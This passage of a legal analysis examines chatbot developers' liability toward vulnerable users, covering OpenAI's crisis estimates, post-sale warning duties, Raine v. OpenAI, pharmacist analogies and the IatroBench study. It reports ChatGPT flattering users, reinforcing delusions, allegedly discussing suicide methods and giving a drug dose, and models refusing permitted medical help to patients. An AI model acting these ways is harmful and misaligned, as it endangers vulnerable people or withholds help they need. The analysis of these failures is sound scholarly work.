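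OpenAI noticed HH quickly because its flattery was ridiculous and people mocked it in public, but a chatbot that quietly agrees with one person's delusion for three months produces no such outcry. In March, Altman and other executives had received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. The reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Their list is not enough to determine how many of these crises ChatGPT caused, but OpenAI had no better list at the time.

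### How many users show signs of crisis

Six months later, OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of crisis in a given week. The table applies them to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
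| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, and the share of messages about suicide includes less explicit ones. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Neither that update nor the company's next one, in May, gave new percentages. If the shares had stayed the same, the numbers would have risen to about 630,000, 1.35 million and 1.35 million.

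The October figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, though Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* treated them as a map of a crisis. Many people were suicidal or psychotic before they opened the app. The estimates are also uncertain. OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods improved, and said it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of rare conversations. Even clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI said its latest update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80 per cent, but it did not give the starting rate, so outsiders could not tell how common such replies still were.

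Finding these conversations is easier than responding to them. Reading one conversation from each of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning would take 1,200 reviewers a five-day week, if each could read 200 a day. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up. Programs have to do most of the sorting, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that these programs sometimes let harmful content through because they rate it as less serious than it is.

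OpenAI now sends alerts to parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* noted that nobody outside the company knew how long the alerts take or how often the system fails to send one. Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (October 2026) covered a report of such failures. A jury would want to know how often the alert system worked, and a careful developer would measure that as it measures the model's replies.

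### The duty to warn after a sale

American product law traditionally focused on the moment of sale. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), Michigan's highest court held that a manufacturer that discovers a hidden defect after the sale must then warn people about it, and many other states have followed. The Iowa Supreme Court's *Lovick v. Wil-Rich* (1999) shows how the duty works.

Wil-Rich had made about 35,000 farm cultivators with wings that folded upright for transport. In May 1993 Leo Lovick stood under a wing to remove the pin that secured it, and the wing fell and injured him. Wil-Rich had received its first report of such an accident in 1983. That year its competitor Deere began tracing the owners of a similar machine to send them warnings and a safety latch, and Wil-Rich knew about the programme by 1987. In 1988 Wil-Rich put a new warning on the machines it was still making, but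 it did not contact existing owners until 1994. It said they were hard to find. The machine that injured Lovick dated from 1981 and belonged to another man, who was at least its second owner.

The jury awarded more than $2 million, but the court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury how much harder it is to warn people after a sale. It adopted a rule from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. A reasonable seller gives a warning after the sale if four conditions hold:

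1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can assume that they do not know about the risk.
3. The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The professors who drafted that rule called post-sale warnings a "monster duty" and "timeless" (Ross, 2003, *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements*). A company that sold a machine 30 years ago may still have to worry about who is using it. The duty is much easier to meet for a chatbot on the developer's own servers, because the developer has accounts for most of its users, can show everyone a message, and can end the problem by retiring the model. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download, however, is in much the same position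 as Wil-Rich.

Smith (2013), in *Proximity-Driven Liability*, predicted this shift when cars were beginning to receive software updates. He argued that courts could expect more of sellers after the sale as sellers gain more information about, access to and control over their products. He also described, for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS 2013), how sellers could "virtually recall" a product by updating it remotely or, in an extreme case, disabling it. Peck (the lawyer, not the engineer Ralph Peck) similarly observes in *Products Liability Revolution* (2022) that a product its maker constantly monitors and updates never really leaves the maker's hands.

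The third condition is the hardest to meet for chatbots, because a deluded user may be unable to act on a warning. He needs the developer to change the model, but American courts have generally not required manufacturers to recall or modify products they have already sold. In *Lovick* the trial judge told the jury that Wil-Rich had no duty to do so. But modifying 35,000 cultivators means finding each one and sending someone to work on it, whereas a chatbot company can make one change for all its users. The company also supplies the service anew each day, so a plaintiff could argue that in June it has the ordinary duty not to offer an unreasonably dangerous service, whatever it knew when it launched the model in January.

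The Character.AI ruling gives this argument some support. Judge Conway held that, on the facts alleged, the companies had a duty "either to lessen the risk" they had created or to make sure people were sufficiently protected from it (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). Lessening the risk could include changing the model. However, Hogan Lovells' *Litigation readiness strategies for evolving AI product liability rules* reports that courts and regulators differ on whether makers of medical AI that continues to learn must keep monitoring it and warning people about it.

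A warning also requires somebody inside the company to pass on bad news. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a case in the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire, a man was seriously injured when he fell off the back of a golf car at a racetrack in 2006. Three years before the accident, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in the same way had asked the manufacturer, Textron, to put a warning on the back of its cars. A company lawyer asked for more details but apparently told nobody else at Textron. The court let the claim go to trial. An email to Altman about a relative's delusions could matter in a case against OpenAI in the same way as the family's request did in this one.

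### Whether failing to look is itself a breach

Under the Restatement rule, a company is responsible for the risks it knew about and those it should have known about. New Jersey's rule is similar. In *Feldman*, the case about the antibiotic that discoloured a child's teeth, the court said that later knowledge, "both actual and constructive", can oblige a manufacturer to notify users (quoted in Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*). Constructive knowledge is what the company would have found out had it taken reasonable care to look.

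Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a developer becomes a fiduciary when it offers an assistant that people use for months, that presents itself as being on their side, and that invites them to depend on it. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, exercises judgement over another person's interests and must put those interests first. Its duty of care includes finding out what it needs to know to decide competently. A user who reads one reply at a time cannot see that his beliefs have drifted over several months, but the developer could see the pattern in data from many users. Lange concludes that a developer that could detect such a pattern but does not look has already breached its duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm or no harm occurred.

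This would be wrong as a statement of current negligence law, because an uninjured user has no claim and an injured one must show that looking would have made a difference. Lange offers his theory as a guide to how companies should organise themselves, not as a basis for individual lawsuits. Critics of earlier proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries have doubted that a company can serve its users faithfully while its business depends on keeping their attention. A regulator could still adopt the duty without the fiduciary label, and penalise a developer for not looking even if nobody had yet been hurt.

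His argument also helps in an ordinary negligence case, to answer a developer that says it had no idea. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had grounds for suspicion well before 2025. In 2020 its researchers were already worried about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to let people create AI friends, with whom they often fell in love. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had tested the underlying model with questions about suicide and eating disorders, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

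OpenAI eventually investigated in late 2024, when its researchers and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This was a good reason to start examining heavy users' conversations, although it does not prove that heavy use harms anyone, because lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

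Lange accepts that the duty to monitor is limited by what is reasonable, but he would not let the developer decide that alone. If the developer says that monitoring would cost too much, he thinks independent reviewers should see its data and cost estimates and be free to publish what they find. Negligence law does not require this, but a court can still calculate the cost, as in the example where 20,000 extra conversations cost the invented company $52,000 a year, and ask the developer which of the figures is wrong.

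### Privacy

People may object that looking for distress means reading what users say when they are most vulnerable. Lange concedes that a duty to know gives the developer more power over its users. Stored conversations can also reach strangers. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI complains that the newspaper, which is suing the company, demanded 20 million randomly chosen ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI said it was removing personal details from them. Even so, a person who suspects that a lawyer may read the conversation might not mention suicide.

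OpenAI said in the same post that it planned to encrypt messages so that nobody else could read them, "even OpenAI". Programs would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of human reviewers. Lange regards encryption as a legitimate limit on what a developer must find out if the developer adopts it to protect privacy, but as an evasion if the developer adopts it in order not to know. He wants developers to document their reasons so that others can review them, but he leaves open how the duty to look for problems should give way to users' consent and to rules on keeping as little data as possible.

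Companies usually have several reasons and can write down the most respectable one, so a court would do better to ask whether the developer could have learned what it needed in a less intrusive way. For instance, the developer might have a program grade each conversation and report only a weekly total. But when the total rises, nobody can read the conversations to find out why or to check the program's grades. Asking for volunteers avoids that problem but produces far too little data. If 1 per cent of the invented chatbot's suicidal users agreed to share their conversations, the company would have 300 conversations a week and would expect to find one harmful reply about every 17 weeks. It seems more workable to compute totals automatically for all users and have people read a small random sample of conversations after an alarm.

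OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a compromise of this kind. Signs of danger may appear only across several conversations, so a model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier ones, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. In OpenAI's tests on one model, the summaries improved the rate of safe replies by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 per cent in cases about harming others. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A mistaken note that someone is suicidal could affect how ChatGPT treats that person until the note expires.

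### When the repair causes harm

OpenAI also checked whether the summaries made ordinary conversations worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This suggests that the summaries didn't annoy users, but user preferences were what misled the company about HH. To find out whether a repair hurts anyone, a developer has to look separately at the people who relied on what the repair removes.

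Replika is the best-documented example. Its active users told researchers that they felt closer to their AI companion than to their closest human friend. Lange reports that after an unannounced update changed how the companions behaved, the share of posts about mental health in a user community rose roughly fivefold. People who post are not typical of all users, and a distressed post is not a diagnosis, but any sensible monitoring system would flag a rise of that size.

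Lange therefore thinks that developers should give notice of important changes, explain them and allow people time to adjust. He accepts changes made for genuine safety or legal reasons, provided the developer discloses them. He would object if a developer made its assistant argue with users more often merely because it believed this was good for them, even if it was right. Giving notice is harder when the change repairs a dangerous fault. Suppose the invented chatbot's rate of harmful replies has tripled, and the repair will noticeably change its personality. If 0.15 per cent of its 20 million users are strongly attached to it, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, that is 30,000 people. If one in 100 of them takes a sudden change badly, 300 people will be in distress at once. Two weeks' notice might spare most of them, but the delay would lead to 24 extra harmful replies and, on the earlier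 assumption, about a one-in-five chance that somebody would die.

The company may be able to avoid the choice by repairing the dangerous part first. It could immediately send conversations about suicide to a safer model and leave the chatbot's everyday manner alone until it has warned users. OpenAI already moves some sensitive conversations to safer models.

A company that fixes a safety problem can come under pressure to undo the fix, as OpenAI did after it made ChatGPT less flattering. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, praised users less and challenged delusions more than GPT-4o, and psychiatrists who compared the two considered it safer. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising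 daily use by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and ChatGPT began offering a choice of personalities, including a friendly one. Many people can enjoy a warmer chatbot without harm, but those most likely to choose it may include the people the cooler version was meant to protect.

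## Judging care toward users who react differently

A friendlier ChatGPT may please most users but endanger a few. To decide whether releasing it was careless, a court has to know whether to consider the safety of the average user or that of the users most likely to be harmed. Negligence law has long faced this question, because people with allergies, poor sight or fragile mental health also use public streets and buy everyday products such as deodorant.

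### How a good average can hide a dangerous subgroup

Suppose a company replaces its chatbot with a friendlier version. Of its 100,000 users, 1,000 are prone to delusions.

| Injuries in a year | Old version | Friendlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Among 99,000 ordinary users | 198 (0.2%) | 99 (0.1%) |
| Among 1,000 users prone to delusions | 20 (2%) | 80 (8%) |
| Total | 218 | 179 |

The update reduces total injuries by 18 per cent but quadruples the risk to prone users, whose injuries may be much worse. A company that looked only at the total number of injuries would call the update a success. If bad advice costs an ordinary user $500 and a psychotic episode costs a prone user $50,000, the total harm rises from about $1.1 million to about $4 million.

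Even if all the injuries were equally serious, the lower total would not prove that the company had been careful. Hand's formula applies to particular precautions, and one precaution here is to keep the prone users on the old version. If the company could do that perfectly, there would be 60 fewer injuries, for a total of 119. A jury could weigh those 60 injuries against the burden of sorting the users, including the effects of sorting some of them wrongly.

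### The existing rules for unusually sensitive people

American product law generally requires a warning if a substantial number of people are allergic to an ingredient and consumers would not expect it to be there or to be dangerous. Courts have never set a specific number, and they accept a smaller one when the reaction is severe. In *Wright v. Carter Products* (1957), a woman developed a bad rash from a deodorant. The manufacturer had sold some 82 million jars in four years and received 373 complaints, about one for every 220,000 jars. A federal appeals court held that this low rate did not by itself settle whether the manufacturer should have warned users. OpenAI estimated that about one in 1,400 weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two figures measure different things, since most people with a rash never write to the manufacturer and most people with psychosis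 did not get it from ChatGPT. Still, a developer could hardly argue that users with these signs are too few to consider.

The allergy rule usually requires only a warning. Peanut butter stays on sale because people with peanut allergies can read the label and buy something else. A deluded user may be unable to act on a warning, and a chatbot, unlike peanut butter, can treat each user differently. Cases about careless conduct are therefore a better guide to how the chatbot should behave.

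In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), a garage worker with sight in only one eye was hammering a bolt when a chip of metal flew into his good eye and blinded him. The council knew about his sight but had not given him goggles. Employers did not usually provide them for such work, but the House of Lords held that the council had to consider how much worse an eye injury would be for this man. In Hand's terms, the probability of an accident was the same for him as for his colleagues, but the loss was far greater.

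A defendant may owe extra care even to someone it knows nothing about. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1965), workmen dug a trench in a London pavement and laid a long-handled hammer across the approach as a barrier. The hammer was enough to protect sighted people, but a blind man's stick missed it, and he fell and lost his hearing. About one person in 500 was blind, and blind people often walked alone, so the House of Lords held that the workmen should have allowed for them. OpenAI estimates that a similar share of weekly ChatGPT users, one in 667, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

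Courts also expect defendants to allow for how children behave. After a seven-year-old died from eating poisonous berries in a Glasgow public garden, the House of Lords let his father's claim proceed in *Glasgow Corporation v Taylor* (1922), because the berries looked tempting and nothing warned children about them. Similarly, a company that knows teenagers use its chatbot cannot design it only for sensible adults.

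Another rule, that a defendant takes the victim as found, concerns how much a careless defendant must pay, not whether the defendant was careless. In *Steinhauser v. Hertz* (1970), a 14-year-old girl was physically unhurt in a minor car crash but soon developed schizophrenia. A federal appeals court ordered a new trial so that a jury could consider whether the crash had set off an illness she was already prone to. If it had, the defendants could not escape liability by showing that most girls would have been fine, though the damages could be lower if she might have become ill anyway.

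### Raine v. OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) raises most of these issues. According to the complaint, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, and over thousands of chats it became his closest confidant. In December he told it he found the thought of suicide calming. His parents allege that it later discussed methods with him, discouraged him from letting his family discover his plans and offered to draft a suicide note. He died on April 11, 2025.

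Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26. They make seven claims:

- strict products liability for a defective design;
- strict products liability for failing to warn;
- negligent design;
- negligent failure to warn;
- breach of California's unfair competition law;
- wrongful death;
- a survival action, in which they pursue the claims Adam would have had if he had lived.

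The family suing OpenAI wants damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes an allegation that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This could help the family prove that a precaution was practical.

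The product claim alleges in part that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. If ordinary customers include teenagers doing homework, some of them will be suicidal, and few parents would expect a homework helper to discuss suicide methods with their children. This would count against OpenAI if it argued that the ordinary customer is not suicidal.

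OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted, and that he had been at risk of suicide for years before he used it. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for minors and prohibited use for self-harm.

The hundred referrals suggest that OpenAI had built a safeguard and that it often worked. However, the parents allege that ChatGPT sometimes added a routine mention of crisis services and then kept giving detailed answers. If that is true, the referrals may hurt OpenAI's case, because they show that its system had repeatedly detected the danger. Like the council in *Paris*, the company would then have had reason to take more care with this user. A jury would need to read what ChatGPT wrote before and after each referral.

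Adam's earlier risk is mainly evidence about causation. It could support an argument that he would have died whatever ChatGPT wrote, but it does not show that OpenAI was careful. In California his parents must prove that OpenAI's breach was a substantial factor in his death. If they do, the company cannot avoid liability by pointing out that a less troubled boy would have survived the same conversations. The negligence claims would fail if the jury found that OpenAI was careless but that better safeguards would not have saved him. If the jury found that ChatGPT's replies contributed to his death even though OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution, only the strict liability claims could succeed.

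Suicide makes causation harder to prove because courts traditionally treated it as the person's own act, which broke the causal link to the defendant's conduct. The main exceptions are for defendants who caused the person's disturbed state of mind and for those, such as psychiatric hospitals, with a duty to keep the person safe. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that a church's counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal 24-year-old man to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could argue that it should have no greater duty, since ChatGPT is not a therapist either. The Raines can reply that their complaint is chiefly about what ChatGPT told their son, and that he was a minor.

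No court had settled these questions by December 2026. In February, California Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) placed *Raine* in the San Francisco group of cases. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. The group had grown to 33 suits by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI maintains, a service. If OpenAI wins that point, the Raines would lose their strict liability claims but could still argue negligence.

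### Approving a chatbot for one group at a time

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, argue that a reply suited to most people can be dangerous to someone who interprets it unusually. They imagine a man with poorly treated paranoid schizophrenia who tells a chatbot that a cartel is after him and asks what to do. Advice to call the police or go into hiding would be sensible for someone in real danger but would strengthen this man's delusion.

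Making chatbots more truthful would not solve the problem. Even if the chatbot could tell that the man's belief was false, it would still have to choose between acknowledging his fear, gently questioning the belief and changing the subject. Psychiatrists do all three, depending on the patient's state and how much the patient trusts them. Some dangerous replies make no factual claim at all. The Character.AI chatbot that Megan Garcia's son was talking to before he died urged him to come home to it, a request that would be harmless between most couples.

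A developer can train its model on conversations with patients who have a known disorder, but patients with the same diagnosis differ. One study that Garcia and colleagues cite counted up to 227 possible combinations of symptoms in major depression. Patients' circumstances matter too. Garcia and colleagues describe a patient who panics when his routine breaks down. Snow has closed the only nearby shop, he is afraid of running out of medicine, and the partner who normally calms him is stranded at work. A chatbot that knows only the diagnosis may tell him to call his partner, which could make him feel more alone.

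They conclude that developers can reduce the problem but not eliminate it, and propose a procedure called Dynamic Contextual Certification. Nobody would certify a chatbot as safe in general. Certification would cover one use, for one group of people, under stated supervision, and would proceed in four phases:

1. **Pilot.** Clinicians closely supervise a low-risk use, such as therapy exercises for people with mild depression. They log conversations and collect feedback to find out where the chatbot fails.
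2. **Targeted expansion.** The developer tries the chatbot with a neighbouring group, such as people who have anxiety as well as depression, while trained staff watch for trouble. Good results for mild anxiety do not count as evidence about panic disorder or psychosis.
3. **Conditional general use.** Clinics or the public may use the chatbot, but only for the combinations of use and group that have passed, and the developer keeps records that others can audit.
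4. **Continuous monitoring.** A major update, a new group of users or a newly discovered danger leads to another evaluation, and the chatbot can lose its certification.

The procedure would have caught the problem in the friendlier chatbot example, because results from ordinary users would not count as evidence for users prone to delusions. But it suits a psychiatric clinic better than a general chatbot, because a clinic knows its patients' diagnoses and can decide who gets access. ChatGPT reached suicidal teenagers and people with psychosis without anyone certifying it for either group, and OpenAI usually does not know who they are. Garcia and colleagues also leave open how to evaluate and repair a model that fails in general use and whose workings are so hard to interpret.

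Slow approval would keep some people waiting for help. Supporters of an approval requirement reply that about 23 per cent of Americans have some form of mental illness. They accept that far fewer would misread a chatbot's replies, but argue that rare harms deserve strong precautions if they are severe. That argument is more convincing for a new therapy product than for an improvement to a chatbot that patients already use.

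A court could still adopt the central idea without the four phases. If OpenAI gave 16-year-olds a chatbot that remembered what they confided in it, a lawyer could ask what evidence the company had about that feature and that age group, and good results from adults would be a weak answer.

### The pharmacist's duty as a model for drug questions

Pharmacists also advise strangers about dangerous substances, and courts have spent decades deciding what duty of care they owe. In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986), a patient received migraine suppositories with no stated maximum dose and used far too many. A Pennsylvania court held that a pharmacist must do more than fill the prescription as written, and that the pharmacy should have warned her or contacted the doctor.

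In later cases, courts tied the duty to what the pharmacy knows. Heidi Happel had told a Walmart pharmacy about her allergy to aspirin and similar drugs, and its computer held that information, but it still sold her a painkiller that was unsafe for her. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the pharmacy had a narrow duty to warn her or telephone her doctor, but not to investigate her medical history. In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), Indiana's Supreme Court held that a pharmacist should stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug if the customer is using it up unreasonably fast, at least until the doctor gives explicit instructions. In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), the highest court in Massachusetts held a pharmacy liable for giving a customer a list of side effects that looked complete but omitted a serious one.

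The death of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, shows how these rules might apply to a chatbot. In May 2025 he told ChatGPT that he had taken a large amount of kratom, a plant-based drug, and asked whether Xanax, a sedative, would ease his nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous, but then suggested a dose and offered further help. He died within hours. His parents sued OpenAI a year later, and they have chat logs covering 18 months.

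Under the reasoning in *Happel*, what Nelson had typed was enough to call for a proper warning, with no need to search his past. *Cottam* suggests that a warning followed by a dose can be worse than silence, because it implies that the danger is under control. Under *Hooks*, the earlier months would be relevant if they showed increasingly risky drug use. A careful chatbot could still have answered his other questions, but it would have refused to give a dose, explained that his nausea might itself be a sign of danger, and sent him to a poison centre or emergency services.

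The pharmacist analogy has limits. A pharmacist is licensed and can see a prescription and call the doctor who wrote it, while a chatbot depends on what the user reveals. Nelson had also been drinking, for example, and a chatbot could take that into account only if he mentioned it or was asked. Many states still do not expect pharmacists to warn customers about every side effect. But the analogy gives jurors a familiar comparison. In the epilepsy case, they could ask whether a pharmacist would have written a timetable for stopping the medicine without speaking to the patient's doctor.

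Cases about pharmacists are less helpful for questions about illegal drugs, which pharmacists do not sell. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, an April 2026 analysis by Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon, uses doctors as its model instead. Doctors may not prescribe heroin, but they may tell a patient how to avoid an overdose. Etkin and Joralemon propose a standard with four parts. A chatbot should give information that reduces harm, because a blanket refusal pushes people towards worse sources. It should distinguish this from help in making or obtaining drugs. It should refer people to addiction specialists and other services, so that it is never their only source of advice. The developer should look for danger in aggregate data and voluntary reports instead of tracking individuals, who may stop asking for help if they feel watched.

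The second part is easiest to apply at the extremes, such as explaining how to test a drug for fentanyl, which reduces harm, or how to make methamphetamine, which does not. It is harder to apply when someone asks about the safe dose of an illegal drug, because they may be trying to avoid an overdose or planning to take it for the first time, and the answer is useful for both. State law complicates this further. Oregon and Colorado have legal programmes for psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, while federal law still prohibits it, and chatbots generally do not adjust their advice to the user's location.

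The fourth part would not have helped Nelson, because the signs of danger were in his own conversations. A chatbot can respond to what a user has told it without the company compiling a file for its staff to read. The Petrie-Flom Center's objection to surveillance therefore does not rule out the duty in *Happel*. Using 18 months of stored chats, as *Hooks* might require, comes closer to the tracking that Etkin and Joralemon want to avoid.

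### When caution withholds what a patient needs

A developer worried about lawsuits could make its chatbot refuse almost every medical question. The chatbot would then never write a dangerous timetable for stopping a drug, but it would also fail people who had no one else to ask.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tried to measure this kind of failure. Gringras, a doctor at Harvard's school of public health, wrote 60 medical scenarios in which the right answer was likely to conflict with a model's safety training, except for some where caution was correct. He put each scenario to each of six models ten times, producing 3,600 replies. He scored harm from leaving things out on a scale from 0 to 4, separately from harm caused by bad advice. Twenty-two of the scenarios had two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor asking about a patient.

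In one pair, a patient has taken Xanax three times a day for three years. Her psychiatrist has retired, her family doctor will not prescribe it, and her next appointment is in six weeks. She has ten days of pills left and wants a schedule for reducing the dose. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give her one in all five graded replies but gave one in all five replies to a psychiatrist who described a similar case.

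Across five models, replies to patients scored 0.38 points worse for omissions than replies to doctors. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 returned so many blank replies to doctors that Gringras left it out of the comparison. In the eight pairs that he examined step by step, the models gave patients 69 per cent of the recommended steps that were likely to trigger safety training, and gave doctors 82 per cent. They gave patients 71 per cent of the other steps and doctors 73 per cent. This suggests that the models withhold certain kinds of advice from patients rather than giving them worse answers in general.

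The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on the grader. The 0.38 comes from grading by Claude Opus, which was also one of the models tested. Grading by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was not tested, gave a gap of 0.22. Most of that came from Meta's Llama 4, and Claude Opus showed almost no gap. When two doctors graded 100 replies with Gemini's scoring guide, their scores agreed with Gemini's about as well as with each other's. Under that guide, a refusal scores well if it directs the patient to help they can reach. Under the guide Claude Opus used, the score depends on whether the reply includes each recommended step.

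The Xanax example shows why both approaches are reasonable. Claude Opus warned the patient that stopping suddenly was dangerous, listed the symptoms of an emergency and suggested several ways to get a temporary prescription. Gringras's own model answer accepts that ten days is too short for a safe withdrawal. The parents of the woman with epilepsy might well wish that ChatGPT had given their daughter a reply like that. A psychiatrist can also supervise a patient who follows a schedule, so advice that is safe to give a doctor may not be safe for a patient to follow alone.

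The study also did not test whether fear of liability causes the gap. Gringras expected the gap to be wider in models with more safety training, but the correlation was only 0.10, and a sample of five models can reveal only a very strong relationship. He compares the models to doctors who order unnecessary tests to protect themselves. In a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties, 93 per cent said they practised this kind of defensive medicine. The comparison is plausible, but developers have reasons besides liability to discourage medical advice, including preventing harm.

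In *Defensive AI*, Gringras bases a bolder legal claim on American rescue law, which does not require people to help a stranger but can hold them liable if they start to help, do it carelessly and leave the stranger worse off. In *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), staff moved a sick woman to a department store's infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store had owed her no medical care, but if staff had left her in public view, someone else might have called an ambulance. Gringras argues that a chatbot does something similar if it responds to signs of a brain tumour by reassuring the user that headaches are common, because she may then put off seeing a doctor. He adds that the plaintiff would not have to invent a safer design, since the same model already gives doctors a fuller answer.

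This theory works well for false reassurance. A Florida pastor alleges something like it in a suit described in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, saying that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. The theory is much weaker for a refusal that sends the user to an emergency department, because such a refusal leaves the user more likely to see a doctor. *Defensive AI* also describes the withholding as deterministic and built in by design, which goes beyond what *IatroBench* found.

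Other research supports the concern about omissions. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), doctors rated AI recommendations for harm from leaving out needed steps as well as from proposing bad ones. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that the recommendations in that study could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6 per cent of cases, and that omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. The cases were consultations between doctors, so the models left out important steps even when no patient was asking. Developers who count only bad advice will miss these failures, and courts will encourage that practice if they also count only bad advice.

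### Whether a developer must infer vulnerability

Some precautions protect vulnerable people without anyone needing to identify them. The workmen in *Haley* did not need to ask passers-by whether they could see, because a low fence would have stopped everyone. Similarly, a chatbot could refuse to discuss suicide methods with any user. This would block a few legitimate questions, such as those from novelists, but most users would lose nothing.

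When such a precaution would burden everyone too much, the chatbot has to treat some users differently. Requiring this is easiest to justify when users reveal the danger themselves, as Happel did to her pharmacy. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says that he shared his intense delusions with ChatGPT and that it deepened them. If he did share them, OpenAI could not easily claim it had no sign that he was vulnerable. A duty to guess at an illness from someone's spelling or the times of day they chat is much harder to justify.

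Even a good detector will make many mistakes. Suppose that 0.07 per cent of the invented chatbot's 20 million weekly users, or 14,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will flag 11,200 people correctly and about 200,000 incorrectly. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the chatbot does when it flags someone.

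Suppose that refusing to discuss health or personal problems would prevent an average of $2,000 of harm for each person correctly flagged, but cost each person wrongly flagged $200 in lost help. The benefit is about $22 million and the cost about $40 million, so the refusals do more harm than good. Now suppose the chatbot instead becomes less flattering and more willing to question strange beliefs. This might prevent half as much harm, or about $11 million, but at $1 for each wrongly flagged person, it would cost only $200,000. A court could reasonably expect the milder response from a developer whose detector was far too unreliable to justify the refusals.

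In the example from Garcia and colleagues, the man who believes a cartel is after him is ill, but a few people who say the same thing will be telling the truth. A chatbot that treats them as deluded may do serious harm by talking them out of calling the police. It would do better to ask what has happened and suggest help that makes sense whether or not the threat is real, such as contacting someone they trust and calling emergency services if anyone is threatening them.

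Looking for signs of illness also takes away some of users' privacy, even if the detector is right. In a proposed class action, two ChatGPT users allege that staff at outside companies have reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A developer can limit the intrusion by having the chatbot respond to danger signs within the conversation, without recording the suspected illness on the user's account. But a system that keeps no record of past conversations may miss a pattern that develops over months, such as the one Adam Raine's parents describe. A developer that chooses to store what teenagers confide in order to make its chatbot more engaging will struggle to argue that privacy prevented it from using the same information to protect them.

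## Proving a breach when nobody can explain the failure

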